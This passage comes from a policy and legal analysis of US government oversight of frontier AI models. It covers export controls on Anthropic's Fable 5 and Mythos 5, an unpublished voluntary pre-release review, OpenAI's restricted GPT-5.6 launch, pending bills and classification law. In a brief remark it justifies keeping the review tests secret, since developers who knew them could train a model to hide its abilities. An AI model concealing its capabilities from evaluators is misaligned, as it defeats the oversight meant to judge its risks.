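Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, at home and abroad. The government therefore still had a say in who used Mythos 5 after the formal licence requirement ended.

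### Costs to customers

The controls lasted 18 days, several times as long as Fable 5 had been available. Anthropic had included the model in its subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, and the shutdown covered most of that period. After the model came back, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July.

Businesses could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, but those that had built products on Fable 5 had little protection in their contracts. Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day outage was longer than those service credits usually cover, but shorter than those that might let a customer end the agreement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that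 hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline.

Some of the disruption continued after the model returned. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that Fable 5 performed worse than before.

### The July testimony

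Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House budget hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review companies' applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter, the kind Lutnick sent, does not require their formal approval.

Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, and attributed the decision to the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

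Kessler's answer does not necessarily conflict with the press accounts, because Jassy's call could have prompted an evaluation that decided the matter. But Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, leaving about a day to assess Amazon's evidence. Kessler did not describe any CAISI assessment that supported the order, and according to Anthropic, CAISI judged both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones favourably.

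## How voluntary is the US government's review of new models?

The review that Trump's June order set up is legally optional, but officials have other powers they could use against a company that declines it. They have not published the terms on which they review a model.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

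The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners" and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

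Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the partners receive the model, although press reports often describe the period as a 30-day review before public release. The order does not limit the time between partners receiving the model and its public release, and it gives officials nothing to approve or reject when the 30 days end.

The section's last clause says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials keep their powers under other laws, so the clause gives companies only limited protection. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under it. Just Security adds that the president would have needed authority from a statute to impose a permit system, and the order invokes none.

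Trump nearly signed a version with a longer review. On 21 May, the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, Lawfare reports. The draft would have let companies give the government access to models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump said he disliked parts of it and worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China, CyberScoop reports. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

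Twelve days later Trump signed the 30-day version. University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that little else in the text changed, and that aides had persuaded him the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. The opposition shortened the review, which was voluntary in both versions. The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to Fortune (2026). Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but found the order vague.

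Before the order, CAISI already had simpler testing agreements with five leading developers. The newest, signed on 5 May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI had renegotiated the older two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. The order added a secret threshold, a central role for the NSA and a say for the government in choosing who gets a model first.

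### OpenAI's staggered launch

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, before the agencies had finished the framework. The company showed officials its plans and the model's abilities, and Altman spoke with Commerce Secretary Lutnick two days before the launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners. Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. O'Brien reports that officials had approved about 20 customers by then.

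OpenAI and its chief executive described the government's role differently. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it told officials who they were. But Altman's memo to staff said the government was approving customers one by one. If the memo is right, officials went further than the executive order, which refers to collaborating with a developer to select partners. Quartz (2026) also concluded that the restricted launch went beyond the voluntary framework.

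The new model raised the same security concern as Mythos. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's tests partly support that. On ExploitBench, the model was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and parts of exploits but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

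OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said that government control of access should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. The company agreed because it thought a limited launch was the surest way to a wide release within weeks, and because it wanted a process that companies could repeat for later models.

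Quartz reports that CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad one. The delay was short, but a company that waits for a green light is in much the same position as one applying for a licence, and OpenAI had no published criteria to meet. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the day of the limited launch, argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. CNN reports that companies were also unsure which agency was in charge, because the White House made the request to OpenAI while the Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic.

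### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from sources and press reports. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

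The framework reportedly also limits employees' access to a model during the review. If this limit covers the developer's own staff, a company could lose the use of its best model for up to a month. That might harm the company more than a late launch, since companies use unreleased models in their own research and programming. Such a limit would also give the government some control over models used only inside the company, which many earlier proposals for regulating AI did not address.

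Smaller developers complained that a handful of dominant companies were shaping rules that would affect everyone. They feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Companies that release open-weight models did not know whether they could choose to submit one for review. Others thought the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, because an exempt company can launch sooner but cannot tell customers that the government has examined its model. Nolan notes that the framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review would have had little influence over their developers.

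There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities, and attackers might learn from a detailed hacking test. Neither reason explains why the government must also hide the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or how a company can contest a decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours enforceable AI rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

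The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The request about British testers

Conner's question about foreign governments had already come up in September, when the White House asked for new models to go to American testers before Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic appears to have complied. Stan reports that it did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 and said it was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", but the published order does not mention foreign testers.

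The request may simply follow the sequence set out in the order. If the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it would receive a model after the US government had examined it for up to 30 days. However, outsiders cannot check whether the 30-day limit applies to foreign testers without seeing the framework. A long delay could also make the models less safe, since the institute looks for weaknesses that developers have missed, as it did with Fable 5.

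### The accord and the December deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September, is mostly about how the companies run themselves. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements, as Mascellino explains.

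Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a provision on who approves a release, how long the government may hold a model or who counts as a trusted partner. Those questions remain matters for the June order and the unpublished framework. Basu reports that Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

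Officials have since pressed the companies harder. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December the White House announced dates for the accord's promises. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. These pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the pledges requires a company to delay a launch until an auditor has reported.

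### What a company could lose by refusing

The most serious risk in refusing a request is that the government will turn it into an order. According to the administration, this happened to Anthropic on 12 June. That request concerned a model already on sale, not a review of a new one, but any developer considering a refusal now knows that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market within hours.

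In August, five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model, including when they raise the possibility of export controls if it does not (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked how officials record such demands. An informal demand may leave no record that Congress or a court could examine.

Anthropic is less free than its competitors to refuse a review because of the commitments it made to get the June restrictions lifted. The Commerce Department never defined what would breach those commitments, so Anthropic could not rule out that declining a review would count as a breach.

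A company could also lose government business, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon blacklisted it. O'Brien reports that the dispute arose from Anthropic's ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. The dispute shows that the administration was prepared to take such measures against an American developer that resisted it, but it does not prove that the government would punish a company for declining a review, because the dispute was about a different matter.

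Critics on the left and the right conclude that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described it to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime" concocted in secret. The center warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor launch. These abuses are hypothetical, but under the present system the public might never find out if one happened.

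OpenAI's case only partly fits the critics' account. The company reportedly supported the May draft, with its longer review, so it may well have welcomed the testing. It objected to the government's control over its customer list. "Voluntary" is therefore fairly accurate for the testing, which several developers had accepted before the June order, but much less accurate for the launch date and the customer list, which OpenAI changed at the government's request and against its stated preference.

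### Informal review or a statute?

Supporters of informal review say it can start at once. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a proposal for developers to give CAISI models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, and officials could adapt the tests to each model. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 suggests such a process can be quick. Congress is slower, and one pending bill would delay most of its own provisions by 18 months. In that time, at the doubling rate the British institute estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold.

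The James Madison Institute also feared that later administrations would use any formal checkpoint for new models as a political tool. But officials controlled OpenAI's customer list without a formal checkpoint, and a company has fewer ways to resist an informal process. Under a licensing law, an applicant would normally know what standard to meet and how to challenge a refusal. The senators asked the administration for these protections, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal. They argued that customers and allies will turn to Chinese models if they can't predict whether American ones will stay available.

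A statute would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) makes this argument for placing independent monitors inside AI companies. A voluntary system works only while every important developer agrees to take part, and the least careful one may have the most reason to stay out.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

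| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

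The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, goes furthest towards explicit licensing. Hashim and colleagues describe its approval requirement as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. That description fits what happened with GPT-5.6, but developers can still legally launch without approval today, at their own risk. Under the Act, they would need permission, and the government would have to defend any refusal as a decision under a law that Congress had debated in public.

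The SAFE AI Act is stricter in another way, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately. Written rules can therefore allow fast action, although companies would be about as uncertain as they are now until the standards took effect.

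The original July version of the FRONTIER Act instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any developer can work out whether its model qualifies. The NSA's classified benchmark should track danger more closely, since a large model may be poor at hacking and a smaller one good at it, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

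None of the three proposals is law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Only the SAFE AI Act has any Republican sponsors, and it has one.

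## Does export-control law cover the use of a model over the internet?

Until Congress passes a licensing law, export control is the main legal power officials can use to turn a request to a developer into an order. That power covers sending model weights abroad. It is doubtful whether it also covers a foreigner's use of a model that stays on American servers, which the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026. No court has ruled on the question.

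### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports to protect national security, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so with a long set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part that defines their reach, a company has to answer three questions to know whether it needs a licence:

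1. Is there an item? Items are physical goods, software and "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use something else. The regulations cover almost every item in the United States and American items anywhere in the world.
2. Is the company exporting it? An export is a shipment or transmission out of the country. A company also makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States.
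3. Does this export need a licence? That depends on the Commerce Control List, which gives sensitive items a classification number, and on the destination, the user and the purpose. Unlisted items usually need no licence.

An "is informed" letter changes only the answer to the last question. It cannot make something an export that was not one already.

Whether a deemed export has occurred depends largely on the meaning of "release". A company releases technology or source code when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when the company shares it in speech or writing. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people with protected status.

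### The two provisions behind the June letter

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce Secretary Lutnick based his letter to Anthropic on two provisions. The regulation at 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act, concerns emerging technologies.

Section 744.22 is meant to keep American items away from the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and others, including Iran and North Korea. BIS may send a company a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach one of these services or support its military equipment. The section applies to any item subject to the regulations, whether or not it is on the control list, so Commerce did not first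 have to find a place on the list for Fable or Mythos.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of this section odd because the order covered all foreigners, and adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, which even a hospital in an allied country, such as one in Manchester, would have had to overcome.

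The government's best reply is that the section also covers "diversion", in which an item passes from a permitted user to a forbidden one. Someone in Toronto can lend an account to someone in Beijing, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. Nationality is also a poor test of who might lend an account, since an American citizen can do it just as easily.

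Section 4817 raises a procedural problem. Its text, reproduced by FindLaw, allows interim controls, such as a letter to a single company, so the form Lutnick used was permitted. However, the controls apply to technology that the government has already identified as essential to national security, through a process that involves several departments and must include a public comment period. Lutnick's letter was the first use of this power, according to an export-control expert cited by Dawn.

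Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the order needed no interagency review. That is a reasonable answer for section 744.22, which does not require one, but it does not show that Commerce satisfied section 4817. Unless an earlier process had identified models like Fable, the order seems to have skipped a step the statute requires.

### What the company releases

Even if both provisions allow a letter of this breadth, the licence requirement applies only to exports. Suppose an American company keeps a model on servers in Oregon, and the government has told it to get a licence before exporting the model to any foreigner. An engineer who is an Indian citizen and not a permanent resident of the United States deals with the company in three ways.

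In one case, she works for the company in San Francisco and her job gives her a copy of the weights. The company has released the weights to her, and she could use them to run the model anywhere. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers weights the best fit for export control because they are the technology itself. The Harvard essay also says that access to the weights is probably a release.

The company would still have some arguments. Information meets the definition of technology only if it is needed for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not name one. The company might also compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. If weights counted as object code, the company could let the engineer handle them in San Francisco, though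 sending them to India would still be an export.

Winning this case could also hurt the government. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model and would make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

In another case, the engineer lives in Bengaluru, pays for a subscription and asks the model to correct a spreadsheet formula. She receives a formula but never sees the source code or the weights, which stay in Oregon. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

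BIS's past positions suggest that using a model over the internet is not an export of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules when the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The same reasoning applies to a foreign national using the model inside the United States, because a deemed export also requires a release.

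In the last case, she asks how to manufacture a part for a machine on the control list, and the model's answer contains controlled technical information that is not public. This time the company has sent technology to India in writing. If an employee had emailed her the same instructions, the company could have needed a licence, and it is hard to see why the requirement should disappear when a model writes them. The control would apply to this answer but not to the formula she got the day before.

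### The government's best theories

Commerce has not published a legal defence of its order. The Harvard essay suggests that the department would base its defence on distillation, which means training a copy of a model on the original's answers. Under this argument, a foreign laboratory that can ask a model enough questions to copy it gains the technology almost as surely as if it had been given the weights. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this danger because it has warned that Chinese laboratories distil models.

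The theory has a legal weakness even if distillation transfers much of a model's ability. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which a programmer works backwards from object code to source code. Although this is possible, if difficult, the regulations don't treat giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export. By analogy, the chance that a customer might reconstruct part of a model should not make every use of it a release. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it might justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it is a weak reason to block someone who asks for help with one spreadsheet.

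Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, which treats the model's answers as the technology. An answer that helps someone develop or use controlled hacking tools may be "information necessary" for a controlled item, and the company has clearly released that answer to the user. Under this theory, the government would not need to show that anyone received the model itself.

The difficulty with this theory is that Lutnick's order restricted two whole models, not just their dangerous answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers might help to develop or use. As Rozenshtein says, a ban on all use would make sense under the theory only if the company could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on the disputed evidence about Fable's safeguards. The theory would also apply to any other model that gives the same answers, and Anthropic's tests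 found that several older models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do.

Commerce could also cite a rule on software keys that BIS added in December 2024. Under the rule, a key that lets someone use a program needs the same export permission as the program itself, and a login to a hosted model is similar to such a key. But the rule discusses the initial export of a program together with its key, so it seems to assume that the customer has the program, which Fable's customers never received.

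Some lawyers find the government's position stronger than this suggests. Loveless, an export lawyer, calls it "persuasive" in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, and argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical questions later. The need for speed is a good reason to use a letter instead of a public rule, but it doesn't settle whether a customer's prompt causes an export.

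### Published software and informational materials

Two exemptions could protect a hosted model even if a court decided that access is a release. The regulations do not cover software or technology that a company has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Offering a subscription that anyone can buy is one way to publish. The Harvard essay calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic.

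The exemption fits Fable 5 only in part. Anyone could subscribe, but subscribers could only use the model, not pass it on. Mythos 5 was never open to the public. The exemption suits open-weight models much better, but it still creates a difficulty for the government. If letting someone use Fable releases the model, Anthropic had released it to the general public three days before the order. Otherwise, the company had exported nothing.

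The other exemption, which comes from the law on economic sanctions, protects "informational materials" such as books and films so that information can flow across borders. The Harvard essay treats it as a limit that export regulations lack. However, section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power over anything the exemption covers. The exemption could therefore weaken section 4817 as a legal basis for the letter, but it would not affect the other basis, section 744.22.

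It is uncertain whether a model qualifies for the exemption. Its answers are often ordinary text, but the exemption protects materials that already exist, and a model generates its answer only after the customer asks. The model's weights are even less like a book than its answers are.

The government could have tried sanctions law instead. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so American law can restrict services as well as goods. But the Commerce Department cannot use that power, because it comes from a different statute. Sanctions law also includes the informational-materials exemption, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

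### The Diffusion Rule

The government had controlled AI models through a public rule before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, as entry 4E091 (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Open weights needed no licence because, as Reddie explains, nobody can contain them once a developer has published them.

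The rule addressed engineers who have a copy of the weights. It did not add the model itself to the list, and Mayer Brown says it left open whether a model counts as technology. It would therefore have done little to help Commerce restrict customers who only send prompts.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials told staff not to enforce the rule and planned to publish a formal notice later. A formal rescission went to the White House for review in February 2026, but BIS withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

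The Diffusion Rule is still law, although many accounts describe it as gone. GAO, Congress's audit office, reached that conclusion in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, one month before the Anthropic letter. The rule remains in effect until Commerce finishes repealing it, and the regulations that BIS displayed in August still contained a provision on weights produced abroad. A company that sends advanced closed weights overseas is therefore relying on a promise that the rule will not be enforced.

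### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order to Anthropic, the House of Representatives voted to give the Commerce Department control over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act passed 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but can rent time on them in foreign data centres.

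The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* is worded broadly enough to cover hosted models. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. During the debate, one supporter said the definition concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text contains no such limit. Under the bill, an engineer in Bengaluru who uses a hosted model could need a licence even if she receives only a corrected formula.

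Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power. The House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), supports them. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who wrote the bill, said that export controls on physical items "do not apply to remote access". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said more cautiously that current laws do not "explicitly" cover it.

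This evidence supports the critics but is not conclusive. A court would look first at the words of the 2018 act, and what members of one chamber said in 2026 is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. Legislators also sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. BIS's advisory opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency read its rules for years.

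PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows that the bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August. It will lapse in January if the Senate does not pass it. Even if it became law, it would settle only whether export-control law covers remote use. Commerce would still have to explain why a danger from particular military services justifies requiring a licence for every foreigner.

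### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit without a ruling

On 18 June, two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two House Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, put many of these objections to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), contains 12 questions. They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and the technical tests behind the decision. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public process in section 4817, whether it had measured other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access and by what criteria. They set a deadline of 26 June, the same day Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again.

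The lawsuit could have produced a binding answer. Legion LegalTech sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform. Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 export act and the sanctions law, and that access to a hosted model is not a release. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

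Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later. Legion then dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion in the case. Anthropic had already restored international access by then, and the dismissal left Legion's claims undecided.

Commerce has not given up its interpretation. When Lutnick lifted the requirement on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That wording ends the restriction without conceding that Commerce lacked the power to impose it. In July Kessler told Congress that developers who ignore the voluntary review now know BIS has "tools at our disposal",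 S&P Global reports. A developer facing criminal penalties may well obey a legally doubtful order and negotiate, as Anthropic did, instead of waiting for a court to rule.

If Commerce's interpretation is right, its effects go well beyond Anthropic. Many businesses build hosted models into their own products, and Greenberg Traurig warns that they might have to stop foreign employees and contractors from reaching a restricted model even indirectly, for example through a programming tool that sends it requests automatically. Mayer Brown says BIS may be concerned only with models that have dangerous hacking abilities.

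BIS could make the narrower version official by using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items it has not yet fully classified. It would have to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so every developer could check its own models against them. Even with a listing, a customer's prompt would not be an export unless a court accepted Commerce's reading of "release" or Congress passed a new law.

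## Could a government classify an AI model?

Export controls mainly limit what foreigners may receive, while classification also keeps information from citizens who lack a security clearance, the government's permission to see secrets. American officials can classify a model that the government owns or pays a company to build, but no existing law clearly lets them classify one that a company built with its own money. They may not need such a law, since the NSA reportedly got three leading developers to stop a line of research in the autumn of 2026 by asking them to.

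### Three secrecy laws

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs ordinary classification. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also concern a listed subject, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. A frontier model could meet the last two conditions, since the listed subjects include cryptology and science related to national security, but a privately built model fails the first.

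Lending a model to the government for testing probably does not allow officials to classify it. Trump's June order, as printed in the Federal Register, gives agencies access subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, which implies that the model still belongs to the company. Officials can classify their own test results, as they classified the hacking benchmark, without making the model secret. They might argue that supervising access gives them "control", but Order 13526 defines control as an agency's authority over information that the agency originated.

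A president could rewrite the order, but an executive order mainly instructs the government's own staff. Prosecutors would need a statute to punish a company for publishing its own work. The closest one dates from the early 1950s and makes it a crime to disclose classified information about government codes. Officials probably could not apply it to a private discovery just by declaring the discovery classified.

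The Atomic Energy Act can restrict information that the government doesn't own. Congress passed the original version in 1946 and kept the Manhattan Project's strict wartime controls on atomic information, as FAS's *Security Classification of Information* explains. The Act restricts data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and on the production of their nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers often call this Restricted Data "born secret" because a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created restricted information without seeing a government document.

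Some of a language model's answers could be nuclear data under the Atomic Energy Act, although the model itself is not. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data even if it pieced the instructions together from public sources, and that officials could subpoena the developer to examine the model's answers. It also argues that liability is likely. That seems too confident for criminal penalties, because the Act requires intent to harm the United States or help another country, or at least reason to believe that the disclosure will do so. The Act would also cover only the nuclear answers, so the government could not use it to classify a model for its hacking abilities.

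The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private work once an inventor seeks a patent. Defence agencies review applications, and if one concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison. The owner of a suppressed invention can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. An AI company could receive one for a training method it tried to patent. The company can avoid that risk by not applying, and AI companies already keep their weights and many of their methods as trade secrets.

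### How earlier secrets came out

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government used the Atomic Energy Act to try to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews, but a federal judge still blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. Over the next two decades, most American disputes about secret science concerned cryptography.

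| What the state tried to restrict | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Morland's article (1979) | Six months | A newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case |
| George Davida's encryption device, under a 1978 secrecy order | About two months | Officials withdrew the order after protests |
| Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler, under a 1978 secrecy order | About six months | Officials withdrew the order |
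| An encryption method that Britain's GCHQ discovered in 1973 | 24 years | American academics published the same method in 1977, and GCHQ revealed its own work in 1997 |
| Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, under investigation for illegal export | Three years, to 1996 | Prosecutors brought no charges, and PGP had already spread abroad |
| Daniel Bernstein's encryption code, which needed an export licence | 1992 to 2000 | The government relaxed its rules after losing in court |

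The *Progressive* case shows that a judge may stop a private author from publishing, but it is a weak precedent because the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. Bernstein's case also ended without a final answer. An appeals panel held in 1999 that the export rules unconstitutionally restrained speech, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then changed the rules.

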